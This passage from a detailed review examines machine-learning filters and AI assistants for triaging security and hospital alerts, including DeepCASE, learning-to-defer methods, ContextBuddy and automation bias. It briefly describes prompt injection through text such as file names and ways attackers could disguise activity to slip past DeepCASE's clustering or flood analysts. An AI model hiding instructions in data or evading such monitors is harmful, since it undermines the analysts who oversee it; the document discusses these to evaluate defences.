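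DeepCASE then clusters events that have similar weighted histories. An analyst inspects a sample from each cluster (ten events in the tests) and gives the whole cluster the highest risk level in the sample. DeepCASE discards later events that match a harmless cluster and warns the analyst about those that match a dangerous one. Events that the network cannot explain from their history, or that resemble too few others to form a cluster of five, go to the analyst individually.

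A small sample can miss danger within a cluster. If r of a cluster's N sequences are dangerous, the chance that a sample of k includes at least one of them is

1 − C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten dangerous sequences among 1,000, a sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including one. The analyst would probably label the cluster harmless, and DeepCASE would discard later events that matched it. In the tests, 14.5% of clusters mixed different risk levels, though usually neighbouring ones. Van Ede and colleagues calculate that ten samples either expose the mixture or find its highest risk level about 85% of the time, and that reaching 99% would take 262 samples.

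An evaluation of DeepCASE used 10.5 million stored events from 20 organisations over five months. The first month's events formed the initial clusters, and the rest served as the test. DeepCASE labelled 86.72% of the test events automatically and reduced the number that analysts would have to inspect by 90.53%, compared with a team that inspects every event.

| Method | Reduction in events to inspect | Labels below the true risk level |
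|---|---|---|
| DeepCASE | 90.53% | under 0.01% |
| Throttling, one day | 87.83% | 1.34% |
| Throttling, 15 minutes | 49.77% | 0.79% |
| Expert rules from AlienVault | 30.97% | 0.16% |

One-day throttling alone achieved almost the same reduction, so DeepCASE's main advantage was that it understated the risk far less often. The 90.53% reduction also counts every automatic label as work saved, including warnings that an analyst should check. In the published results, DeepCASE rated about 164,000 events as high risk or attacks, but about four-fifths of these were informational according to the original labels. If analysts checked all 164,000 separately, the reduction would fall to about 88%.

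DeepCASE understated the risk of 47 events, or less than 0.001%, but most of the events in that calculation were harmless. A better estimate of m uses only the roughly 35,000 automatically labelled events of medium risk or worse. DeepCASE dismissed 32 of these (0.09%) as informational. It mistakenly dismissed the first sign of Bladabindi, for example, a program that gives an intruder remote access. DeepCASE flagged another step in every attack that it partly dismissed in this way.

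Even 0.09% may be optimistic, because the original labels came from an existing screening system and its analysts, and the test could not count attacks that both had missed. No analyst took part in the test, and the researchers instead simulated analysts' decisions from the stored labels. Three of the researchers worked for Lastline, the security company that supplied the data. Ndichu and colleagues, who include Ban, nevertheless put both DeepCASE and the 2023 screening study in their highest category of evidence, which is for field studies involving analysts.

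Other systems look for direct evidence of cause by tracing which program started which process on a device. Tracing reveals more than the order of events, but Inam, Oliver and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Filter*, consider it too slow for the tools most companies now use to process events as they arrive.

### Filters for hospital alerts

In *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* (2022), Liu, Kawamoto and colleagues tested a filter on about 3.5 million drug alerts from University of Utah Health. With the threshold set to keep 99% of the alerts that clinicians had accepted, the filter would have removed 54% of all alerts. This was an offline study, so no clinician worked with the shorter list. The 99% figure also covers only alerts that clinicians accepted, which are not necessarily the ones that deserved a response.

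In a later study, which Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced in 2024, Siru Liu, Adam Wright and colleagues used a model to rewrite the criteria that trigger alerts instead of filtering alerts one by one. They trained it on two years of records to predict when staff would dismiss an alert, then turned its predictions into readable rules. One rule was that staff are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in end-of-life (hospice) care. The hospital could then exclude hospice patients from that alert.

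Of the 1,727 suggestions the researchers examined, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians showed that another 20 agreed with best practice. The researchers calculated that these 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts. That is much less than the 54% in the earlier study, but a person can examine each change before it takes effect. A rule that night-shift doctors rarely accept an alert might predict dismissals just as well as the hospice rule, but would be a poor reason to stop showing them the alert. The model also identified dismissals caused by problems with workflow, training or staffing, which removing the alert would only conceal. A calculation on past alerts cannot establish the announcement's claim that the changes maintain patient safety.

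Hospitals can also withhold an AI system's poor advice from clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studied a second model, the auditor, that hides predictions likely to be unreliable and leaves the clinician to judge those cases alone. The study used hospital data to simulate how clinicians and an AI system would jointly predict death, admission to intensive care and readmission.

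When the AI system was more accurate than the clinicians, an auditor that hid the system's worst predictions improved joint performance without making errors more uneven across patient groups. When the clinicians were more accurate, relying on them alone was often at least as fair as using the audited predictions. A hospital would therefore need to know which is more accurate before adopting such an auditor. The auditor worked better when it also had a measure of the AI system's uncertainty. Because the clinicians were simulated, the study cannot show how real ones would react to a missing prediction. They might, for example, take it as a sign that the patient is safe.

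### Mistakes learned from past dismissals

Filters that learn from past dismissals can reproduce the errors of fatigued reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 10 of 20 real alerts and dismiss the other 10, which are then labeled harmless in the training data. The filter learns to remove four alerts of that kind. Reviewers now receive 16 real alerts and still catch 10, so their catch rate on the alerts they receive rises from 50% to 62.5%, although total detection has not changed. The filter has removed 20% of the real alerts, but an evaluation using the same labels would miss this loss because it would count those alerts as harmless. A more attentive reviewer could have caught the four alerts before the filter was added, but now won't see them.

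The risk is greatest where alert fatigue is already severe. The Seoul emergency doctors mishandled more than half of the warranted alerts, so a filter trained on their responses would probably treat many of those alerts as examples of what to remove.

A team can try to correct the labels before training. The security staff who worked with Ban and colleagues had escalated only 593 alerts in 2017. The researchers searched for closely related alerts, using shared web addresses and file signatures among other clues, and raised the number labelled critical to 2,239. Some of the additions may have been duplicates that staff had good reason to leave alone. The search also started from alerts that someone had escalated, so it could not find a kind of attack that everyone had dismissed. To find such mistakes, a team needs evidence that does not depend on the original reviewers' decisions, such as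 later patient outcomes, confirmed break-ins or a fresh review of randomly chosen dismissals.

### Finding out what the filter removed

A reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alert at least leaves a record of the decision that someone can check. No person reviews a suppressed alert, so the team may never learn that the filter was wrong. The standard remedy is to review a random sample of suppressed alerts, but the sample must be large when real cases are rare.

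If a random sample of n alerts contains no real ones, the share of real alerts could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose a SOC suppresses 10,000 alerts a day and reviews 100 of them at random. After 30 days it has checked 3,000 alerts and found no real ones. Up to 0.1% of the suppressed alerts could still be real, or 300 over the 30 days. A SOC that usually sees 20 real alerts a month can barely tell from this result whether m, the share of real alerts that the filter suppresses, is 2% or 50%.

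The SOC can get a better estimate from the same effort by checking more of the alerts that scored just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely, and correcting for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total. It should still check some low-scoring alerts, because the filter may give an unfamiliar attack a very low score. It can also check after every confirmed incident whether the filter had removed an early warning. Sending seeded cases through the filter measures m more directly, but only for the kinds of attack the testers think to include.

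### New attacks and attackers who adapt

A filter's accuracy can decline as software, staff and attacks change, a problem known as data drift. Ban and colleagues traced most of their filter's errors to new attacks. When they added data from July 2022 to the training set and tested on the following four months, the filter missed about 56 critical alerts, compared with 270 in the original five-month test. Much of the difference therefore came from July. Van Ede and colleagues found that monthly updates raised the share of events DeepCASE could handle from 87% to 93%, with little change in accuracy.

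Retraining can correct for drift, but the filter affects the data available for it. Analysts judge only the alerts that the filter passes, so an attack that it wrongly suppresses never receives a correct label. If the team treats suppressed alerts as harmless, each round of training reinforces the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of suppressed alerts also helps with this problem, because it gives the model some labels that do not depend on its earlier decisions.

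Attackers may also disguise their activity as something the filter has learned to ignore. Van Ede and colleagues simulated this by inserting random events into the ten-event histories of risky events. With five inserted events, the share that DeepCASE could not classify and sent to analysts rose from 20% to 36%, and with ten it reached 98%. A clumsy disguise therefore makes an event more likely to reach an analyst, provided that the filter passes anything unfamiliar to a person.

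An attacker who knows how DeepCASE has clustered past events could choose the extra events more carefully. Van Ede and colleagues found that this could work for 6.32% of clusters, where the same event also appeared in a harmless cluster with a different history. Most of these events were single steps in larger attacks, so another step might still expose the attacker. An attacker could instead flood analysts with unfamiliar sequences. A sudden flood would look suspicious, but a gradual increase might not, and it could bring their workload back to what it was before the filter. Ndichu and colleagues report that studies of filters in real use seldom mention defences against such attacks.

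## Dividing cases between AI and people

The filters in the previous section can only remove an alert or pass it on. An AI system can take over more of the work by closing some alerts, escalating others and leaving the rest to a person, but it needs a rule for who decides each case. The simplest rules depend on how familiar the alert is or how confident the AI system is. Better rules also depend on how well the person would judge the alert, which can change over a shift.

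### How A2C routes an alert

A2C is the framework of automation, augmentation and collaboration from the first section. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, set it out in a 2024 article that CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* describes as a vision paper. Tariq and colleagues, an overlapping group, worked out the mechanism and tested it in simulations.

A classifier identifies known threats, and a second model, the rejector, decides which alerts the classifier handles. The rejector scores how closely each alert resembles the classifier's training examples. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier judges the alert and no person is involved. Otherwise the alert goes to an expert, along with the reason for the deferral, the classifier's probability for each known threat and any relevant threat reports. The expert then chooses whether to judge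 the alert alone or explore it with an AI collaborator.

The first decision is the riskier one, because nobody sees the alerts that the classifier handles. The rejector also has to learn from familiar examples alone, since the team has no examples of threats it hasn't met. The best rejector that Tariq and colleagues tried on network attacks sorted 96.4% of cases correctly. Familiarity is an imperfect guide to difficulty. A familiar alert, such as one about an odd login, can be ambiguous every time it occurs. An alert about newly installed software may be unlike anything in the training data, yet take an analyst seconds to dismiss.

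Tariq and colleagues tested the whole framework on image datasets and on KDDCup99, a collection of network records from 1999. They trained the classifier on five types of attack and held back 17 others. In the most favourable setting, a simulated expert could recognise the five familiar types and ten of the others. The classifier alone scored 33% on the full set. Deferral to the expert raised this to only 35%, because the expert didn't know most of the remaining cases' types either. Joint exploration raised it to 96%.

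The researchers got that last figure by assuming that the expert and the AI collaborator solve every case they explore together. When they assumed that the pair solves half of those cases, the score was 66%. The simulation therefore shows how much successful collaboration would improve the score, but not how often collaboration succeeds.

A second experiment did not make this assumption. It used instances of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to simulate both the AI collaborator and three analysts with different levels of experience. The most successful pairs scored 85.7% on seven unfamiliar attacks, with half marks for advising caution. But all seven cases were attacks, so an analyst who called everything an attack would have scored 100%.

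Other frameworks divide the work by task. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke et al., 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. A task's level depends on its complexity, its risk, and how much people trust the AI system to do it. For instance, a SOC might let an AI system close backup alerts by itself but require a person's approval before it disconnects a server. The paper illustrates the framework with an AI assistant in a simulated SOC.

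### Learning to defer

The rejector in A2C is an example of rejection learning, in which a model declines to decide cases it is likely to get wrong, whether or not a person would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel, introduced learning to defer, in which a model is trained both to classify cases and to pass on those that a person would judge better.

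In its basic form, training minimises the total loss of the model and the person together:

total loss = Σ { (1 − sᵢ) × Mᵢ + sᵢ × (Hᵢ + k) }

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model defers case i and 0 if it decides the case itself. Mᵢ is the loss from the model's answer, Hᵢ is the loss from the person's answer, and k is the penalty for using the person's time. The best policy is to defer whenever the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than k. If the person were equally accurate on every case, Hᵢ would be constant and the rule would reduce to rejection learning, with a fixed penalty for declining to decide.

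Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about each of two alerts. An analyst would be right about the first 95% of the time and about the second 60% of the time. A confidence threshold treats the two alerts alike. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and the analyst's time on each alert counts as a loss of 0.05, deferring the first alert to the analyst lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.10, while deferring the second raises it from 0.30 to 0.45. The model should therefore handle the second alert itself, despite its 30% chance of being wrong.

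Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the model give up accuracy on cases the person will handle and improve on the ones it keeps. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag trained the two together by adding "defer" to the labels the model can choose. Training rewards the model for choosing "defer" on cases the expert got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method leads to the best division of cases.

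All of this requires past cases that record both the true answer and the person's answer. SOCs and hospitals often lack the true answer for alerts that people dismissed. The person's answers may also come from a time when the workload was different. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* that the deferral rule usually stays fixed after training. If the analysts later become fatigued, the model keeps sending them cases they no longer judge well.

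An early medical example is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. It works with an existing diagnostic AI system and needs only three facts about each past patient: the system's score, the clinician's judgement and the true diagnosis. From these it learns in which score ranges clinicians were more reliable than the AI system, and it sends new patients with scores in those ranges to a clinician. On stored cases from UK breast screening, its developers reported 25% fewer false positives than the usual process with two readers, without more missed cancers, and 66% less work for clinicians. However, the clinicians had made their judgements before CoDoC existed, so the test could not show whether they would judge as well if they saw only the cases it passed on.

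### When review is worth its cost

The best division depends on the cost of errors as well as on accuracy. Suppose an alert has a 4% chance of being a real threat, missing a threat costs 500, and escalating a harmless alert costs 10. Closing the alert costs 20 on average (0.04 × 500), and escalating it directly to a senior analyst costs 9.6 (0.96 × 10). A third option is to have a tier 1 analyst review it first. The review costs 2 in time, and the analyst misses 15% of threats and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts. The expected cost is

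2 + (0.04 × 0.15 × 500) + (0.96 × 0.05 × 10) = 5.48

so review is the best option. If fatigue raises the analyst's misses to 60%, the middle term rises from 3 to 12 and review costs 14.48. Direct escalation is now better. The alert and the AI system's estimate are the same in both cases, and only the reviewer has changed. Review stops being worthwhile once the analyst misses more than about 36% of threats.

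Direct escalation shifts the burden to a senior analyst, who must now handle these alerts even though 96% of them are harmless. If that analyst becomes fatigued too, both cost figures are too low. A SOC with tired tier 1 analysts can use this option for a few hours, but using it for months may just move the fatigue up a tier.

Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows which alerts a person should judge. The AI system needs to label each alert as harmless, a threat or indeterminate. It closes the harmless alerts, escalates the threats and sends the indeterminate ones to a person for review.

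| Analyst's miss rate | AI closes the alert | Analyst reviews it | AI escalates the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | below 0.6% | 0.6% to 8.9% | above 8.9% |
| 60% | below 1.2% | 1.2% to 2.4% | above 2.4% |

The system could wait for more data or request another test instead of sending an indeterminate result to a person at once. The section on hospitals describes sepsis alerts that have an indeterminate output and screening programmes that use AI to divide mammograms between readers.

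Analysts may not have time to review every case in the middle band. They should then prioritize the alerts for which review saves the most compared with the lower-cost automatic option. Review saves 4.1 at a 4% chance of a threat (9.6 − 5.48), 5.8 at 2%, and 1.8 at 1%. The 4% alert is more likely to be real, but the 2% alert should come first because closing it and escalating it cost almost the same (10 and 9.8) and neither is a good option.

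A team can add an artificial penalty to each review and raise it until the number of reviews fits the time available. With a penalty of 3, the band for the rested analyst shrinks from 0.6–8.9% to 1.3–5.3%. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) uses the same technique to choose an alert threshold. The chosen threshold maximises the benefit of detected attacks minus the costs of false alarms and review, without producing more alerts than analysts can handle.

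A rule that responds to fatigue also needs an up-to-date estimate of the analyst's miss rate. Seeded tests can estimate this rate, but too slowly to track changes within a shift. A SOC is more likely to know how its team's miss rate typically changes with the hour of the shift or the number of alerts already judged, and could adjust the band accordingly.

### Learning from analysts' feedback

Jalalvand and colleagues tried to make the deferral rule adapt as analysts work. In their system, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback (L2DHF), four classifiers jointly assign each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. The system then searches for a match among alerts that analysts have already judged. If it finds one, it reuses the analyst's priority. For each remaining alert, another model either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers the alert to an analyst.

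This second model is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. It gets 9 points for deferring an alert that the analyst then corrects to critical, but only 1 for an alert that the analyst corrects to normal. It loses 5 points if the analyst agrees with the classifiers, and gets nothing if it doesn't defer. Considering only the immediate reward, deferring is worthwhile if the classifiers are more than 36% (5/14) likely to be wrong when the correction would be to critical, or more than 83% (5/6) likely when it would be to normal.

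The researchers simulated 12 weeks in a SOC that receives about 400 alerts an hour, using two public collections of network traffic. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for deferred alerts, each of which took 1 to 4.5 minutes. For comparison, a fixed rule deferred any alert on which fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

| Measure | UNSW-NB15 data | CICIDS2017 data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on critical alerts, classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
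| Accuracy on critical alerts, fixed rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy on critical alerts, L2DHF | 97.7% | 100% |
| Critical alerts that L2DHF had time to process | 99.7% | 63% |
| Deferrals per hour, first 500 hours | 16 | 13 |
| Deferrals per hour, last 500 hours | 10 | 13 |

The accuracy figures for L2DHF and the fixed rule cover only the alerts each had time to process. On the CICIDS2017 data, L2DHF processed 10% of all alerts before the analyst's time ran out, and the rest kept the classifiers' priorities. Its accuracy on all critical alerts, including those it did not reach, was about 86%, still far better than either alternative. The gain on the UNSW-NB15 data matters less than it seems, because the classifiers ranked nearly all the critical alerts they misjudged there as high, one level too low, and analysts would still have looked at them promptly.

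Jalalvand and colleagues also report that L2DHF's deferrals fell by 37% on the UNSW-NB15 data, from 16 to 10 an hour. This compares L2DHF with its own early performance. The fixed rule deferred fewer alerts than L2DHF on those data, and L2DHF's deferrals did not fall on the other dataset. Part of the drop may come from the training method. To explore its options, the model chose at random 75% of the time at the start and about 7% by the end, and random choices defer many alerts unnecessarily.

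The fixed rule is also a weak baseline. Jalalvand and colleagues call it learning to defer, but it uses only agreement among the classifiers and does not learn which cases the analyst judges well. Their results do not show that L2DHF would outperform a deferral model trained as Mozannar and Sontag proposed.

The biggest limitation is that no real analyst took part. The feedback came from the correct labels in the data, so the simulated analyst never made a mistake or got tired. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a real analyst's mistakes would be stored with the other judged alerts, with no way to revise them. Every later alert that matched a misjudged one would then get the wrong priority without anyone seeing it.

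Fatigue could also distort the rewards. An analyst who accepts the classifiers' priorities without checking them always agrees, and the model loses 5 points for each agreement. The model would therefore learn to defer fewer alerts to the analyst. Deferrals also fell in the simulation, but here they would fall because the analyst had stopped correcting mistakes. To tell the two causes apart, a SOC would need to plant test cases that the classifiers get wrong.

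### When more human review lowers detection

Human review of every alert sounds like the safest policy, but it can lower detection. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a SOC with three detectors, which watch the network, individual devices and industrial equipment. An event raises an alert if any detector flags it. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a share r of the alerts, chosen at random, and the system acts on the others automatically. The analysts recognise 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless alerts, so

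final detection = 0.984 × (0.90r + 1 − r)

final false alarms = 0.143 × (0.05r + 1 − r)

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review almost eliminates false alarms, but analysts also wrongly dismiss one in ten of the attacks that the detectors caught. At the simulation's base rate of 2%, 10,000 events include 200 attacks. Moving from 12% review to full review would miss about 17 more of these attacks and avoid about 1,170 false alarms. Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review is better unless a missed attack is more than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example, it was 50 times as bad.

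Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies between none and all, but their equations do not support this. Both results change linearly with r, so if each error and each review has a fixed cost, the total cost is also linear and is lowest with either no review or full review. An intermediate amount could be best only if the simulation included something it leaves out, such as accuracy that falls as analysts review more, or a system that sends them the most doubtful alerts first.

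The fall in detection also depends on what happens to alerts that nobody reviews. The simulation assumes that an automatic response always stops the attack, but many SOCs leave unreviewed alerts in a queue, with no effect. Detection would then be 0.984 × 0.90r, where r is the share of alerts that analysts review. That is about 11% when they review 12% of alerts, and it would rise with every additional review. The simulation's result is therefore relevant to a SOC that already lets its software block accounts or isolate machines without approval.

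Aljumaily and colleagues assume that analysts stay 90% accurate however many alerts they review, and they list this assumption among the limitations. If reviewing every alert raised the miss rate to 60%, as in the fatigued analyst's case, the SOC would stop only 39% of attacks.

### When people get only the hard cases

Automating the easy cases may make a person's job worse. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators in automated industries lose the practice they need for the difficult tasks that remain. The same could happen to analysts who no longer see routine alerts, particularly new analysts, who would have learned from them. Aljumaily and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which automation erodes analysts' skills, their lower accuracy strengthens the case for more automation, and their skills decline further.

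Automating easy alerts also reduces workload by less than it reduces the number of alerts. If an analyst receives 360 easy alerts that take one minute each and 40 hard ones that take ten, the work takes 760 minutes. Automating all the easy ones removes 90% of the alerts but only 47% of the work, and the analyst then spends the whole shift on hard problems.

Reviewers may also be less accurate on the cases the AI system passes to them than on the mixed queue where the team measured their accuracy. In the cost example, suppose the analyst misses 15% of threats overall but 40% of those in the hard cases. Reviewing a hard alert then costs 10.48, more than the 9.6 for escalating it directly. A team that used the 15% figure would wrongly choose review, even if its analysts were fully rested.

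Learning to defer partly addresses this objection because it compares the model with the person, and a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. A model may mistake a new backup job for data theft, while the analyst who approved the job can judge it in a few seconds. Jalalvand and colleagues describe a variant called learning to complement, which also assigns the AI system cases that are hard for people but easy for the system. When a team has several analysts, the system can send each case to the person most likely to judge it correctly, which also spreads the difficult work.

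A2C offers joint exploration for cases that are hard for both AI and people. Deferral alone did poorly on the KDDCup99 attacks, which shows why Tariq and colleagues added this option. But their experts were simulated, so the study cannot show whether real experts would find joint exploration less tiring than working alone.

The team could also leave a random sample of routine alerts in the analyst's queue. This would preserve some practice, and if the analyst judges the sample without seeing the AI system's decisions, the team can use it to check those decisions. Reviewing 20 alerts at one minute each would take 20 minutes of a shift. But nearly all of them would be harmless, so real threats would make up a smaller share of the queue, which could strengthen the low-prevalence effect. The team could add seeded attacks to offset this, but that might increase false positives.

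## AI that investigates alerts alongside the reviewer

An AI system can also do part of the investigation for alerts that still reach a reviewer, and leave the decision to them. This can save a lot of time, but the reviewer then has to judge the AI's work as well as the alert.

### What an assistant does with one alert

The first section described an account that copied several thousand files at three in the morning. An assistant built on a language model looks up the account's owner, its recent logins, the destination of the files and any scheduled jobs. It also searches closed alerts for similar ones, and might find 11 earlier night-time copies from the same server, all of which analysts closed as backups. It proposes a verdict, such as "probably a backup, 94% confidence", and links each reason to the supporting record. The analyst can accept the verdict, open the records, ask more questions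 or reject it. The section on security operations covers trials of Microsoft's assistant and a field study of what analysts ask a language model.

The assistant saves time mostly by gathering records. If an analyst spends eight minutes of a ten-minute investigation searching for records, the assistant can cut the investigation to about two minutes. The analyst loses that saving by repeating the search to check that it was complete. Reading only the verdict saves almost all ten minutes, but the analyst will then never catch the assistant's mistakes.

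Language models sometimes invent facts, and an attacker can hide instructions for the model in text it will read, such as a file name (prompt injection). Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how often an assistant invents facts and how well it resists prompt injection, along with investigation time and analysts' workload. None of these measures shows how often analysts notice that the assistant's verdict is wrong.

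Checking an assistant is also extra work. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues divide a SOC's work into 29 functions and judge that most already require at least some slow, deliberate thought. They propose a thirtieth function, supervising AI agents.

In another design, the AI shows the evidence but gives no verdict. For the copied files, it might list the 11 previous backups as evidence that this is another backup, and a login from an unfamiliar machine an hour earlier as evidence of theft. The analyst has to weigh the two, which takes more effort than accepting a verdict.

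### ContextBuddy

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested an assistant of this second design. ContextBuddy learns from past investigations which information analysts consulted for which alerts, and suggests what to look at for a new alert. It shows how strongly each piece of information counts for or against each type of attack, without recommending a type.

Records of real investigations are scarce, so the researchers trained ContextBuddy on simulated analysts, programs that had learned by trial and error to request information and classify network events. They paired it with the same simulated analysts on new alerts. The analysts' F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. The simulated analysts accepted a suggestion whenever the extra information made their classifier more confident. In about 15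 cases, accepting a suggestion changed a correct decision to a wrong one.

The researchers also tested 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified 12 alerts, four in each of three conditions. Each set had two easy alerts and two on which the underlying model had low confidence.

| Condition | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All information | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
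| Only the information ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see more | 65.4% | 183 seconds |
| ContextBuddy alone | 75.0% | – |

ContextBuddy's selection raised the number of correct answers from 34 to 45 out of 52, a gain of 21.1 percentage points, which the paper reports as 21.1%. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were for alerts about harmless events that the model tended to mistake for attacks. Nobody classified these alerts correctly with all the information on screen.

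Participants probably had some AI help in the first condition too, because they rated how much they used and trusted the AI-generated explanations there. If so, the experiment compared more information with less, rather than AI help with none. ContextBuddy also didn't give a verdict in any condition, so the experiment cannot show whether withholding one makes people more accurate.

All participants got the option to see more information in the last part of a 90- to 120-minute session, so tiredness may have lowered those scores. Participants said the full and selected views sometimes pointed to different answers. When that happened, some followed ContextBuddy and others trusted their own reading. Singh and colleagues suggest that this mode requires more expertise and plan to test professional analysts.

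### Confidence and uncertainty signals

Many assistants attach a confidence score to each verdict. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts with 90% confidence are right. Even with calibrated scores, an analyst has to weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm to decide whether to escalate. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold formula from the section on false alarms gives 1/11, so the analyst should escalate any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack, including one with a 20% chance.

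Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a screen that shows calibrated confidence, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation based on a threshold. They simulated analysts with fixed rules, one for each type of screen, rather than testing the screen on people. They applied the rules to stored network records scored by two detection models, a logistic regression and a random forest.

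| Simulated screen | Escalate at or above | Missed attacks (regression / forest) | False alarms (regression / forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence score | 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence, uncertainty and recommendation | 9% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

The fall in missed attacks is large, but a rule that escalates alerts at 9% will normally miss far fewer attacks than one that escalates at 50%, regardless of what the reviewer sees. No condition combined uncalibrated scores with the 9% threshold, so the simulation cannot show how much calibration contributed. The uncertainty signal had no effect. It was meant to escalate uncertain alerts that scored below the threshold, but the researchers defined high uncertainty as a score of 45% to 55%, and the 9% rule already escalates all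 of those alerts.

Chowdhury and Tanvir also conclude that showing uncalibrated confidence makes analysts miss more attacks, but this result comes from their assumption that analysts who see such scores wait for a score of 70%. Even so, the forest's misses barely changed, and its total cost fell slightly because it raised fewer false alarms. The proposed screen would also send 50% to 57% more false alarms to the next analyst than the screen without scores. The simulation counts these as a cost but leaves out any effect on that analyst's attention.

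The researchers plan a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners will judge the same alerts on all three screens. The study could show whether people follow a recommendation to escalate an alert that is probably harmless.

### When the assistant is usually right

A good assistant changes the reviewer's task from finding rare attacks to finding the assistant's rare mistakes. Suppose 1% of alerts are real and the assistant wrongly calls 5% of the real ones harmless. A reviewer who handles 40 alerts a day would see a real attack about every two and a half days, but one the assistant had called harmless only about once every 50 working days. The low-prevalence effect would make those cases easier to miss, and each correct verdict gives the reviewer another reason not to check the next one. Automation bias can therefore lead to missed attacks just as distrust does, with the reviewer closing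 alerts because the assistant is usually right rather than because the monitor is usually wrong.

Automation bias can strongly affect even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for more experienced readers, from 81% to 25% among the moderately experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

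The study used no real AI system, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, so its figures do not predict how often errors would occur with a working product. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did compare advice with no advice. Compared with no advice, correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice made them less likely.

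Training does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group's ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors, while the other group's were error-free. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the erroneous suggestions scored significantly lower.

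People also defer to AI advice more when it is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This fits the earlier evidence on air traffic controllers, who kept responding to alerts they could quickly check on radar. An assistant that links each reason to a readable record should therefore be safer than one that writes a persuasive summary, as long as analysts open the links.

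### Whether the pair beats its better member

An AI assistant can make people more accurate, yet a person working with it can still be less accurate than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

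| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| Same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| Same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Same, for creating content | +0.19 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, but it differed significantly from the loss for decisions. Judging alerts is a decision task, so the loss is the relevant result here.

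How well a person and an AI system do together can depend on which is better alone, as two tasks with the same experimental design show. The AI system was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. The AI system was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI system.

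A simple condition shows how much this matters. Let a be the assistant's accuracy, k the share of its correct verdicts that the reviewer keeps, and r the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects. The pair's accuracy is

ak + (1 − a)r

and it exceeds the assistant's own accuracy only if

(1 − a)r > a(1 − k)

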